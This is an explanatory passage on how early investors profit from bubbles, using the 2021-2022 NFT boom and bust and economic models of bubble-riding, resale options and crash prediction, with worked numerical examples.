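# How early investors profit from financial bubbles they expect to collapse: the NFT boom, and a comparison with circular financing among AI companies

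## What a bubble is, and how the NFT market rose and fell

A financial bubble is a period in which an asset's price is well above its fundamental value because buyers expect to resell it. Fundamental value is what the asset is worth for the income or use it will give its owner, apart from resale. Historians and economists have used the word "bubble" for the Dutch tulip trade of the 1630s, internet shares in the late 1990s and many episodes in between. In most of them, some people bought early, sold near the top and kept a large profit. Economists disagree about how they did it. They may have seen that the price was too high and planned to sell in time. They may have believed in the asset, or happened to sell at the right time. Or they may have driven up the price by deceit and sold to the people they had deceived.

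The trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs) in 2021 and 2022 is a good test case for these explanations. An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that records who owns an item, usually a digital image. Because anyone can read the ledger, researchers can see each sale's price, date, and buyer and seller accounts. Similar questions now arise about AI companies that invest in, lend to or guarantee the debts of their customers.

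### Price and fundamental value

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $5 a year forever, and investors want a 5% annual return on investments this risky. The fundamental value of the share is then $100, since $5 is 5% of $100. Now suppose it trades at $160. A buyer who keeps it earns about 3.1% a year, less than investors require, so the purchase makes sense only if the buyer expects to sell for more. If the buyer sells after a year at $200, the return is 28%, including the dividend. If the price has fallen back to $100, the buyer loses $55, or 34%, even after the dividend.

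An investor who is sure the share is worth only $100 may therefore still buy it at $160. If those two outcomes are the only ones possible, the purchase earns at least the required 5% on average when the chance of selling at $200 is 63% or higher. Economists say an investor is riding a bubble when they buy or hold an asset they believe is overpriced and plan to sell it before the price falls.

Nobody can observe fundamental value, because it depends on dividends many years off and on the return that investors demand for waiting. If the dividend in the example grows by 2% a year, the value is now next year's dividend divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate, $5 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about $167, and the share is slightly cheap at $160. Two people can honestly disagree about whether a price is a bubble, and the facts that would settle the question lie in the future. Even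 a crash does not quite settle it, because bad news can lower a value that was reasonable given what people knew before.

Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring only the price. In *Selection-Neglect in the NFT Bubble*, Huang and Goetzmann (2023) use what they call a modest definition of a bubble, a rise in value by orders of magnitude followed by a dramatic fall. This definition can be checked, but only in hindsight, and it doesn't explain why buyers paid what they did.

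### Short selling, and what happens without it

An investor who thinks a price is too high can bet on a fall by selling short, which means borrowing a share for a fee, selling it at once, and later buying a share to give back. Someone who sells the share above at $160 and buys it back at $100 keeps $60, less the fee and any dividend due to the lender. If the price first climbs to $250, the same person is down $90, and the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. Such costs and risks, which economists call limits to arbitrage, often stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price even where short selling is easy.

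When short selling is impossible, pessimists' opinions don't affect the price. Suppose there are 10,000 identical tokens and 40,000 people who might each buy one, and their valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). The 10,000 people with the highest valuations end up with the tokens, and the price settles near 0.75 ETH, the lowest valuation among them, even though the average across all 40,000 people is only 0.5 ETH. If everyone in the half with the lowest valuations decided the tokens were worthless, the price would not change, because they have no tokens to sell.

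If the pessimists could borrow all 10,000 tokens and sell them, the market would need 20,000 willing holders instead of 10,000, and the price would drop to 0.5 ETH. The gap between the two prices grows with disagreement. If opinions had ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6 ETH, the price without short selling would have been 0.55 ETH. Disagreement probably grew in the NFT market. Huang and Goetzmann found that the spread of sale prices on SuperRare, an online marketplace for digital art, jumped in November 2019 and kept widening until early 2022.

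### How people bought NFTs in 2021

A newcomer began with a wallet, which is an account on the blockchain. Anyone can see a wallet's contents by looking up its public address, but spending or transferring them requires a private key, which the owner keeps secret. One person can open several wallets, so the number of wallets doesn't show how many people own them.

The buyer then chose a collection, a set of NFTs issued together on one theme. *Investor Experience Matters* (Oh, Rosen and Zhang, 2022) uses the example of SupDucks, a collection of 10,000 pictures of cartoon ducks. Most collections of this type have between 5,000 and 10,000 items. The issuer put a program called a smart contract on the blockchain and set a price. To mint an NFT, the buyer sent that price in ETH to the contract, which created a token and placed it in the buyer's wallet. Buyers also paid a "gas" fee to the operators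 who process Ethereum transactions, and this fee rose when demand for a mint was heavy.

Issuers usually fixed the mint price in advance, so when more people wanted a collection than there were tokens, the excess demand could raise the price only in later sales between owners, called secondary sales. Most of these took place on the marketplace OpenSea, which took a commission, and the issuer received a royalty on each resale. Because no two tokens are alike, traders followed a collection through its floor price, the lowest price at which any of its NFTs was on offer. This is an asking price for the least wanted items, so an owner in a hurry might get less.

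Art sold somewhat differently on SuperRare, where invited artists sold single works at a listed price or by auction and gave up 15% of the first sale. By June 2022, 5,510 investors owned the platform's 35,211 works.

NFTs gave their owners a few limited benefits. Oh and colleagues compare an NFT to a certificate of authenticity and note that lawyers still dispute whether it gives a legitimate claim to the artwork. Owners used the images as profile pictures, and in January 2022 Twitter began to show verified ones in a hexagonal frame. Some collections ran private chat groups or parties for owners only. An NFT paid no dividend, so its fundamental value was whatever a collector would have paid for the picture and the company of other owners if resale had been impossible. That value could not be inferred from market prices because so many collectors also hoped to resell.

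The uniqueness of each token also made short selling difficult. A short seller can repay a borrowed share with any share of the same company, but someone who borrowed and sold an NFT would have had to buy back that same token from its new owner, who could name any price. Sceptics in 2021 could do little except decline to buy.

### The boom

NFTs had existed for some years before most people heard of them. In June 2017 the software studio Larva Labs released CryptoPunks, 10,000 small pixelated faces, and gave 9,000 of them away. In March 2021 the auction house Christie's sold a digital collage by Mike Winkelmann, an artist known as Beeple, to the crypto investor Vignesh Sundaresan for $69 million, according to CryptoSlate's *The rise and fall of NFTs*. Huang and Goetzmann treat the auction as the event that brought NFTs to wide attention and opened a new market for speculation. By some measures,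 they write, prices of NFT art rose more than 10,000-fold between the summer of 2019 and the autumn of 2021, so the rise began well before the auction.

NFT trading volume rose about 260-fold, from $94.9 million in 2020 to $24.9 billion in 2021, according to figures that Oh and colleagues cite. Part of that volume was wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or an accomplice to create the appearance of real sales. On SuperRare, volume generally changed about a year before prices did.

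The NFT market peaked at different times by different measures, so whether a given seller got out before the top depends on the measure used. The CryptoPunks floor price peaked at 125 ETH on 29 August 2021, but its dollar peak, $477,924, came on 18 October, according to CoinGecko's *CryptoPunks Price* page. Monthly sales across the market peaked in September 2021 at nearly $4.8 billion. The average NFT still sold for over $6,800 in January 2022, and OpenSea had its record day on 1 May 2022, with $2.7 billion of transactions.

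### The fall

*The NFT bubble is showing clear signs of bursting* (Morris, 2022) reported, using data from the market tracker NonFungible, that by early March 2022 the average sale price was below $2,000 and daily sales had dropped to $26 million, from $160 million in January. Monthly sales were about $1.9 billion in June and $390 million in September, 92% below the peak of a year earlier. The business magazine Fortune (2022) counted $9.34 million of transactions on OpenSea on the last Sunday of August. That was more than 99% below the record set on 1 May, though this compares the marketplace's best day with a slow one. The number of users had fallen by only about a third, so many people were still trading, but with far less money.

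Recorded prices understated the early part of the decline because a price is recorded only when a sale takes place. Suppose ten owners each paid 2 ETH and most bids have since fallen to 1 ETH. If nine owners refuse to sell at a loss and one finds a buyer who still pays 2 ETH, the only recorded sale is at 2 ETH and the record shows no decline. Huang and Goetzmann found this kind of reluctance on SuperRare, where sellers facing a loss asked about 25% more than sellers with a gain.

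They then estimated what the unsold works would have fetched, first by taking the midpoint between the latest bid and the latest asking price for each one, then with a statistical model of which works sell. Both methods produced a price index well below the one based on completed sales alone. The modelled index also turned down much earlier, so a trader who watched only completed sales would have seen the downturn late. The correction covers one art marketplace, and they note that other researchers, who studied five large collections, judged the effect there economically insignificant.

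### Prices in ETH and prices in dollars

Sellers priced most NFTs in ETH, whose dollar price also moved a great deal. An NFT's dollar price could therefore fall because its ETH price fell or because ETH fell against the dollar. Fortune (2022) reported a case in which both happened. A buyer paid 265 ETH, then worth $1.03 million, for CryptoPunk #273 in October 2021 and sold it the following May for 55 ETH, or $139,530. The loss was 79% in ETH and 86% in dollars. If ETH had kept its October value, the 55 ETH would have been worth about $214,000, so about $74,000 of the loss came from the fall in ETH's dollar price.

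The same trade can make a profit in ETH and a loss in dollars. ETH lost about 59% of its dollar value between the start of 2022 and late August. Someone who bought an NFT for 10 ETH in January and sold it for 12 ETH in August made 20% in ETH but lost about half in dollars. Oh and colleagues measure investors' returns in ETH, which suits people who would have held the currency anyway. The dollar return is more relevant for people who changed dollars into ETH to buy an NFT.

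### What is left in 2026

The decline after 2022 was uneven. Sales were $4.1 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $1.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to CryptoSlate. The exchanges Bybit and Kraken and the electronics maker LG all closed their NFT marketplaces. In the week to 17 November 2026, sales were $35.11 million across 617,503 transactions, or about $57 per transaction, according to EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline*. At that pace, annual sales would be about $1.8 billion, some 7% of the 2021 total.

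Counts of participants are less reliable. CryptoSlate puts the number of active trading wallets at over 500,000 at the market's peak and under 20,000 by 2025, while the November 2026 tally had 86,041 buyers, nearly three times as many as the week before.

BeInCrypto's *NFT Market Cap Slides Near Record Lows as Ethereum Drop Erases Blue-Chip Gains* gave June 2026 floor prices for three well-known collections: 32.5 ETH ($53,254) for CryptoPunks, 9.05 ETH ($14,828) for the Bored Ape Yacht Club and 4.48 ETH ($7,335) for Pudgy Penguins. The CryptoPunks floor had risen by 1.5 ETH over the preceding month but had lost about a quarter of its dollar value. By late July it was 32.28 ETH ($62,161), slightly lower than in June in ETH but a sixth higher in dollars. It was down 74% in ETH and 87% in dollars from its 2021 peaks.

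Even these floor prices may overstate the market's value. CoinGecko valued the CryptoPunks collection at $621 million by multiplying the July floor by the number of Punks. That day, trading in the collection totaled 32.99 ETH, roughly the price of one Punk. Few owners could have sold near the floor at the same time.

Businesses that depend on NFT trading have shrunk along with it. NFT Price Floor, a data service, announced that it would close on 30 June 2026 for lack of funding. Blur overtook OpenSea in trading volume soon after launching in 2022, but it no longer led on Ethereum in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 NFTs & Gaming Outlook*. It has since announced that it will close its marketplace and end new loans against NFTs, according to White in *Blur NFT marketplace to shut down*. OpenSea and its rival Magic Eden have moved into general token trading. Tomlin (2026) writes in *32 NFT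 predictions that aged like milk* that even the leading projects have, with few exceptions, fallen sharply in value, broken promises or been abandoned.

Someone who took a free CryptoPunk in 2017 and sold it in August 2021 made a fortune. The blockchain records the date and price of the sale but not the reason for it, so a seller who foresaw the crash looks the same as one who believed in NFTs but needed money for a house. Even for sellers who foresaw the crash, that foresight may have mattered less than having paid so little at the start. The three explanations differ on whether the people who sold early at a profit expected the collapse, and whether they profited because of that expectation.

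## The view that informed investors ride bubbles on purpose

Some economists think that people who sell near the top of a bubble often knew the price was too high and held on because it was still rising. These economists had to answer an old argument that this cannot happen.

### The argument that nobody would ride a bubble

Take again the share that is worth $100 and trades at $160. Ignoring dividends and interest, suppose everyone knows that the price will fall to $100 by 31 December. On that day nobody pays more than $100. Anyone who pays more than $100 on 30 December therefore loses money a day later, so nobody does that either. The same applies to every earlier day, so the bubble never starts. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes this process as a race in which each trader wants to sell just before the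 collapse, and so before everyone else, which moves sales earlier until the bubble has no time to grow.

Bubbles are hard to explain even without a known last date, if all traders are rational. Santos and Woodford (1997), in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles*, studied general conditions under which such bubbles could exist and concluded that these conditions are relatively fragile. Private information doesn't help much either. Levin cites the "no-trade" theorem, which rules out speculative bubbles among rational traders who start from the same beliefs, even if some of them know more than others. The intuition is that a rational buyer will wonder why a well-informed owner wants to sell. (Traders who start from different beliefs escape the theorem, which gives a separate explanation of bubbles.)

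So somebody has to be willing to buy at a bad price. Few economists doubt that such buyers exist, but defenders of efficient markets say that informed traders will sell to them until the price returns to fundamental value. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from value must lose money on average, and he found it implausible that speculators do. A theory that informed investors ride bubbles therefore has to explain why they don't correct the price and why they would want to own the asset.

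### Why informed traders may leave a wrong price alone

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts with a trade that looks riskless. Two futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell at a later date, cover the same German government bonds. The London contract is priced at DM240,000 and the Frankfurt contract at DM245,000. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000, the trader must pay DM5,000 at once. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the two prices would eventually have met.

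Most professional traders use other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients cannot judge the trade, so when they see a loss, they conclude that the manager may be less able than they thought and take money out.

Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example with an asset worth 1. Pessimistic sellers have pushed its price down to 0.90, and specialist funds have put all of their 0.20 into it. Then the pessimism deepens by 0.10. The funds' holdings lose value and clients also withdraw a little money, which leaves the funds with 0.164 and the price at 0.764. If the funds still had 0.20 to invest, the price would be 0.80. The funds sell part of their holdings when the asset is cheapest, which is when they expect to earn the most from it.

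That example concerns an underpriced asset, but a fund that sells short during a bubble has the same problem. It reports losses as long as prices keep rising, and its clients may leave before the bubble bursts. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, found that prices can stray far from an asset's value even when that value is not in doubt. Nobody can predict how far the beliefs of uninformed traders will drift, and this risk alone stops informed traders from betting heavily against them.

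Limits to arbitrage explain why informed traders fail to end a bubble, but not why they would buy into one. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) points out that a trader who faces only these limits still wants to be short. Yet hedge funds were heavy owners of technology stocks in the late 1990s.

### Buying ahead of trend-followers

One reason to own an overpriced asset is that other people buy whatever has just gone up. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, argued that informed traders who expect this will buy before the trend-followers do, and that their purchases may start the trend. Adding informed speculators can therefore widen price swings around fundamental value, whereas Friedman expected it to narrow them.

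*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) restates the model with explicit prices. Suppose a share is worth $100, and on day 1 informed traders learn that it will pay $110 on average. Everyone else learns this on day 2. Also on day 2, trend-followers buy one share for every dollar the price rose on day 1. All other investors will sell two shares for every dollar the price exceeds $110.

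Without informed traders, the price doesn't move on day 1, so the trend-followers see no rise, and on day 2 the price goes to $110, which is what the share is worth. With informed traders, the price jumps to $120 on day 1 and stays there on day 2. At $120 the trend-followers, who saw a rise of $20, want to buy 20 shares, and the other investors, who think the price is $10 too high, want to sell 20. The informed traders can work this out in advance, so they are willing to pay up to $120 on day 1. On day 2 they sell to the trend-followers and go short at $120 on a share that will pay $110 on average, so they expect to profit from having pushed the price above its value.

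This result depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner add a third trading day and assume that trend-followers react only to the previous day's change. Informed traders can now sell to the trend-followers on day 2 and buy the shares back on day 3 at the same price. They bear no risk and need no extra reward. The price goes to $110 and stays there. Without informed traders, it would overshoot to $115 on day 3, so speculation stabilizes the price in this version.

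Other economists have also questioned whether the extra $10 in the two-day version is a bubble. They argue that it is the short sellers' reward for bearing the risk that the share will pay more than $110.

In both versions the price jumps once, when the news reaches the informed traders, rather than climbing for months while more people realise that it is too high.

### A market where traders learn one after another

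*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models that situation. A share index begins to rise at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r, because of a real improvement such as a new technology. The rise is justified until a random date, when the shares' value stops keeping pace but their price keeps growing at g. From then on, a growing fraction of the price, the overpriced fraction, would vanish in a crash.

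The bubble starts at a random time, with rate λ. If λ is 0.1 a month, the price has about a 9.5% chance of diverging from value each month if it hasn't already done so, and the average wait is ten months.

The model has two kinds of traders. Behavioral traders believe that a new era has begun in which the price will grow at a rate g forever, so they keep buying. Informed traders notice the overpricing at different times, spread evenly over a period η. If η is ten months, a tenth of them notice each month. A trader who notices in month 30 knows that the overpricing began between month 20 and month 30, but not how many others have already noticed.

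The behavioral traders have limited money, so they cannot absorb any more shares once a fraction κ of the informed traders has sold, and the price drops to fundamental value. No single fund can cause this. Brunnermeier and Nagel note that the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion of capital, while all Nasdaq stocks together were worth over $5 trillion in 1999. Even if too few informed traders sell, the bubble bursts when the overpriced fraction of the price reaches a ceiling. Abreu and Brunnermeier include this final date because it is the assumption least favorable to bubbles and the one that backward induction requires.

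Backward induction still fails here, because the traders don't share knowledge of the date. Suppose the overpricing began in month 30 and η is ten months. The last informed trader notices in month 40, and from then on all of them know. But that trader can't rule out that the overpricing began only in month 40, in which case some others would remain unaware until month 50. It therefore takes until month 50 for everyone to know that everyone knows, and the next level of shared knowledge takes ten more months. Backward induction requires all of these levels at once, which economists call common knowledge, and the traders never reach it.

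### When to sell

An informed trader who has noticed the overpricing must decide at every moment whether to hold on a little longer. Holding earns the gap between g and r. The danger is that the crash comes in that moment and wipes out the overpriced fraction. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that the trader should sell everything as soon as

chance of a crash per month × overpriced fraction = g − r.

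If the price grows 5 percentage points a month faster than interest and a crash would erase 20% of it, holding pays as long as the chance of a crash is below 25% a month.

To find the size of the bubble at the crash, suppose that all informed traders wait equally long between noticing the overpricing and selling. The bubble then bursts when the trader who noticed ηκ months after the overpricing began sells, because a fraction κ of informed traders has sold by then. If the bubble is still standing when a trader is about to sell, less than a fraction κ has sold, so the overpricing began at most ηκ months before that trader noticed it. If it began exactly ηκ months before, the crash happens as that trader sells.

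The trader therefore needs the probability that the start date lies at the very beginning of a window ηκ months long. Because the start arrives at the constant rate λ, the earlier dates in the window are somewhat likelier than the later ones. At a point s months into the window the probability density is proportional to e^(−λs). It has to add up to 1 over the window, so at s = 0 it equals λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)). This is the chance of a crash per month that the trader faces. Putting it into the selling rule and solving for the overpriced fraction gives

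overpriced fraction at the crash = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ.

Abreu and Brunnermeier prove the same formula. They also prove that the equilibrium is unique if traders who noticed the bubble earlier never sell after those who noticed it later. Brunnermeier repeats the formula in lecture slides on bubbles.

### Two worked cases

In two hypothetical markets, the price grows 5 percentage points a month faster than interest and λ is 0.1. In the first, it takes 10 months for all the informed traders to notice the bubble, which bursts when 30% of them have sold. The window ηκ is 10 × 0.3 = 3 months, 1 − e^(−0.3) is 0.259, and the overpriced fraction of the price at the crash is 0.05 × 0.259 / 0.1, or about 13%. In the second, it takes 20 months for all of them to notice, and the bubble bursts when 60% have sold. The window is 20 × 0.6 = 12 months, 1 − e^(−1.2) is 0.699, and the overpriced fraction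 is about 35%.

The formula gives the size of each bubble but not its date, which depends on how fast the overpriced fraction grows. If that fraction grows by 2 percentage points a month up to a ceiling of 40%, for example, the date can be calculated.

| | 10-month market | 20-month market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash when a trader sells | 39% a month | 14% a month |
| Overpriced fraction at the crash | 13% | 35% |
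| Price above value just before the crash | 15% | 54% |
| Wait between noticing and selling | 3.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Crash, in months after the overpricing began | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Informed traders who sold in time | 30% | 60% |
| Informed traders who had noticed but still held | 35% | 27% |
| Informed traders who had not noticed | 35% | 13% |

The bubble grows larger in the 20-month market because each trader thinks an immediate crash is less likely. With a 3-month window, the bubble has few possible start dates, so there is a high chance that it began on the one that would mean a crash is about to happen. A 12-month window spreads the probability over four times as many dates, so a trader accepts a much larger possible loss before selling. Slower learning and a higher threshold for collapse both lengthen the window, and the formula contains only their product. However long the window,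 the overpriced fraction in these markets can't exceed (g − r)/λ, or 50%. If all informed traders noticed the bubble at the same moment, the window and the bubble would both shrink to zero.

The 10-month market also shows where backward induction stops. If traders expected the bubble to last until it hit its ceiling in month 20, each would wait 3.9 months after noticing it before selling. But then 30% of them would have sold by month 6.9, so a trader who foresees this waits only 3.7 months. A trader who foresees that waits 3.6 months, and so on. The usual argument continues these steps until the wait is zero, but here they stop at about 3.5 months, because an earlier crash is also a smaller one, and fear of a small loss no longer outweighs a gain of 5% a month.

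Sometimes the informed traders don't affect when the bubble collapses. If the ceiling in the 20-month market were 30%, the bubble would collapse by itself in month 15, when only about 46% of them would have sold.

These results hold only if the gap between price and value opens slowly. Otherwise informed traders would want to sell even before they noticed the overpricing, so they would not ride the bubble. The overpriced fraction must be below 13% after 3 months in the 10-month market, and below 35% after 12 months in the 20-month one. If value grew only at the interest rate once the overpricing began, the fractions would be about 14% and 45%, and both conditions would fail. So the theory fits a boom in which value keeps improving for some time, though less than the price does, and fits badly when the price rises sharply without such improvement.

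### Who sells, and in what order

In this model, informed traders sell in the order in which they noticed the overpricing, regardless of when they bought. Each holds as much as possible until a chosen moment, then sells everything and stays out. The last to sell before the crash do best. After interest, they get a higher price than the first sellers get, by about 16% in the 10-month market and 82% in the 20-month market.

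Riding the bubble adds less than those figures suggest, because any informed trader could have sold on the day they noticed it. If the crash doesn't come first, waiting 3.5 months in the 10-month market adds about 19% after interest, and waiting 5.5 months in the 20-month market adds about 31%. A gain of that size would explain only a small part of the profit for someone who bought an NFT at mint and sold it for a hundred times as much. The rest would come from having bought early, which doesn't require any view about a crash.

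Some informed traders lose by riding the bubble. A trader who notices the bubble in month 5 of the 10-month market plans to sell in month 8.5, but the crash comes in month 6.5, leaving this trader about 6% worse off than if they had sold at once. Such traders know what the winners know and follow the same rule, but they noticed the bubble later. The successful riders' profits come from the behavioral traders, so informed traders as a group can profit from a bubble that they could have ended together.

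News can bring the crash forward. Abreu and Brunnermeier consider surprise events that carry no information about value but that every trader who has long known about the overpricing will notice. If enough of them take the event as a signal to sell, the price collapses by far more than the news seems to justify. If too few sell, everyone learns that the overpricing began later than they had feared, so even those who had sold buy back, and the bubble is stronger for a while. A sudden price drop can work the same way. Abreu and Brunnermeier say that a date everyone knows in advance, such as Friday, 13 April 2001, has no such effect. They concede that there are many possible signals and that traders might equally well ignore them all, so the theory can't predict which news will matter.

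### What the model takes for granted

The behavioral traders are the least developed part of Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. These traders buy because they mistakenly believe in permanent growth at g, but the paper doesn't investigate where such beliefs come from. In a footnote, Abreu and Brunnermeier sketch one setting, which they admit is simplistic, where overconfident traders with limited money require a return of g and wrongly expect an early warning if value stops keeping pace. Doblas-Madrid (2012), in *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, notes that such theories are usually criticized for assuming irrationality, for having prices that hardly respond to sales, or for working only under very exact conditions, and then builds a version of the model in which all traders are rational. So the result does not seem to depend on irrational traders, although a reader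 who finds them plausible for 1999 or 2021 may not object to them.

Abreu and Brunnermeier also assume that informed traders are indifferent to risk, know g, λ, η and κ, and agree that the asset is overpriced. Real investors know none of these numbers. Abreu and Brunnermeier argue that disagreement about whether there is a bubble would probably prolong it. Fund managers have another reason to hold, because clients who compare them with their rivals may punish them for staying out while the price rises.

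The assumption that matters most for NFTs is that informed traders can't see each other sell. The price doesn't react until a fraction κ of them have sold. If it fell a little with every sale, an observer could work out when the selling began, and from that when the overpricing began, and the bubble would unravel. Abreu and Brunnermeier think their main results would survive in a market where prices move for many reasons at once, and Doblas-Madrid's title refers to a model with that kind of uncertainty. In the NFT market, however, every sale was on a public ledger. A trader in 2021 could have watched the wallets of well-known collectors and seen them empty. One person can hold several wallets and most sellers were anonymous, so the trader would have had an incomplete picture of who was leaving, though a better one than shareholders had in 1999. The inability to sell short is less of an obstacle,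 because informed traders can ride a bubble by selling only what they own, and their sales can still exhaust the remaining buyers.

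## The view that early winners were sincere or lucky

On this view, people bought NFTs in 2021 because they sincerely believed in them, and those who came out ahead were lucky. Many buyers did believe in what they bought, and in any large group of believers some will happen to sell near the top. Some economists who hold this view doubt that anyone can recognize a bubble before it bursts.

### Whether anyone can see a bubble in advance

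The economist Eugene Fama holds that prices at any moment reflect what everyone in the market knows. If a price were clearly too high, he argues, investors would stop buying and the bubble would not get far. His 2013 Nobel prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, calls the word "bubble" treacherous. For Fama, a rise followed by a fall is not enough to show a bubble, because somebody must have been able to tell beforehand that the fall was coming. Robert Shiller, who shared the prize that year, drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996. Prices then doubled, and fell only much later.

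WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013) reported Fama's complaint that after each crash, journalists find someone who predicted it but never check that person's earlier predictions to see whether this one was luck. Fama would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) responded to this challenge by looking for predictable declines in US industries. They quote the lecture's definition of a bubble, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". They define a run-up as a return of at least 100% over two years, both in total and in excess of the market's return. The industry must also have gained at least 50% over five years, which excludes industries that were only recovering from a slump. A crash is a fall of at least 40% that begins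 within the next two years. They found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, and 21 of them ended in a crash.

For a US industry picked at random, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%. It was much higher after a large rise, and the same was true in other countries:

| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | Average US return over the next two years, less the market's | Run-ups in other countries that crashed |
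|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 67% |

The average returns support Fama. After a 100% run-up, an industry did about as well as the market over the next two years. Returns were lower after the largest run-ups, but there were so few that chance could explain the difference.

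Crashes became much more likely, but the average return did not fall because the other industries kept rising. The 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, for an overall average of about zero. Investors who held through a crash did not always lose money. Precious-metal shares reached the 100% threshold in December 1979, more than doubled over the next nine months and then lost 48%, but two years after reaching the threshold they were still up 9%.

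An investor who knows that a crash is likely still doesn't know when to sell. In the 21 crashes, the price peaked on average six months after the industry reached the threshold, at 30% above its level then. Computer hardware shares reached the threshold in March 1999 and rose another 113% over 17 months. Someone who sold $100 of them short that March would have been down $113 at the peak, although the shares were 32% below their March 1999 price two years later. An owner of NFT art who sold after the first doubling would have missed nearly all of the rise.

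Greenwood and colleagues still conclude that their evidence meets Fama's standard, because investors can see more than the price. Prices had risen more abruptly in the run-ups that crashed, with growing volatility and larger gains among young firms. On average, 34% of the firms in these industries had issued new shares in the past year, against 22% in the run-ups that didn't crash. Trading volume was high in both groups, so it didn't distinguish them. Six of the eleven features they tested still predicted crashes after they allowed for the flukes that come from testing many features at once.

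An investor who sold on the basis of such features would hardly have gained over one year but done significantly better over two. Greenwood and colleagues admit that these trading rules benefit from hindsight about which features worked. They also warn that their 40 run-ups are a small sample and overlap, with four from the dot-com boom alone. An early seller could thus have had good reason to expect a crash but still needed a good deal of luck to choose the right month.

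### Honest uncertainty about a new technology

A high price can be reasonable when nobody knows how much a new technology will earn. The share with the $5 dividend in the earlier example is worth about $167 if investors are sure of 2% growth a year. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, expected growth is still 2%, but the share is worth $300, the average of $100 at 0% growth and $500 at 4%. Uncertainty adds about $133 to the price because fast growth raises the value much more than slow growth lowers it. If growth turns out to be 0%, the price drops from $300 to $100. The price chart then looks like a burst bubble, although nobody overpaid given what they knew.

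Pástor and Veronesi, in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, applied this reasoning to technology shares. They calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would justify Nasdaq's peak prices, and judged that amount high but plausible. Their calculation shows that reasonable people could have paid those prices, but not that the actual buyers reasoned this way.

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that stock prices in a technology boom may fall even when the technology succeeds. At first only a few firms use the technology, so investors can diversify away the risk that it fails. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt it, its performance affects everyone's wealth and diversification no longer removes the risk. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers prices. Good news about the technology outweighs this effect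 early on, but not later. Investors in the model never expect a fall. The rise and fall is visible in hindsight partly because researchers study the technologies that the economy did adopt, which nobody could identify in advance.

As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi cite the Nasdaq, whose volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002, and American railroad shares, which fell more than other shares up to 1857.

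In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the 2009 model with its original settings. They found a bubble in prices only in a simplified version, in which the technology is either adopted on one fixed date or not at all. Shortly before that date, a little good news can make adoption much more likely, so the risk jumps. If adoption can happen at any time, the risk builds gradually and the price keeps rising.

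The 2009 model also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready found that the profitability of dot-com firms fell along with their share prices. This finding is weaker evidence against the simpler argument about uncertainty, because investors who learn that profits will disappoint should mark prices down.

An NFT earns no profits, but people could be uncertain about how much collectors would one day value it. Someone who saw a 2% chance that a picture would be worth 100 ETH to its owner, and a 98% chance that it would be worth nothing, could sincerely pay 2 ETH for it. That buyer would most likely lose the full 2 ETH without having made a mistake.

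### Disagreement and the option to resell

Buyers can also sincerely disagree about what an asset is worth, and each may then pay more than their own estimate. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) calls investors speculative when they would pay a higher price for an asset they can sell later than for the same asset with no chance of resale.

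Suppose Ana and Ben can each buy a share that will make a single payment in two years. In one year there will be news about the company, and they agree that it is equally likely to be good or bad. Ana thinks the share will be worth $150 after good news and $50 after bad, while Ben thinks it will be worth $110 or $90. Interest is zero, so both think the share is worth $100 today. There are many people like each of them, and nobody can sell short.

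After good news, people like Ana will bid the price up to $150. After bad news, people like Ben will pay $90. Both can foresee this, so each is willing to pay $120 today, the average of the two prices. If Ben buys, he plans to sell to someone like Ana after good news, at a price he will consider $40 too high. If Ana buys, she plans to sell to someone like Ben after bad news.

Neither expects a collapse, since on average they expect next year's price to be the $120 they pay today. Unlike the informed traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, Ben thinks $120 is a fair price for a share that someone else may soon value more highly. If Ben sells at $150, the $30 profit is luck, because the news could as easily have been bad.

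The extra $20 in today's price is the value of the resale option, the right to sell to someone who later values the asset more highly. It depends on short selling being difficult. If people like Ben could sell short as easily as people like Ana could buy, and both groups had the same amount of money, the price would settle near $130 after good news and $70 after bad, so today's price would be $100.

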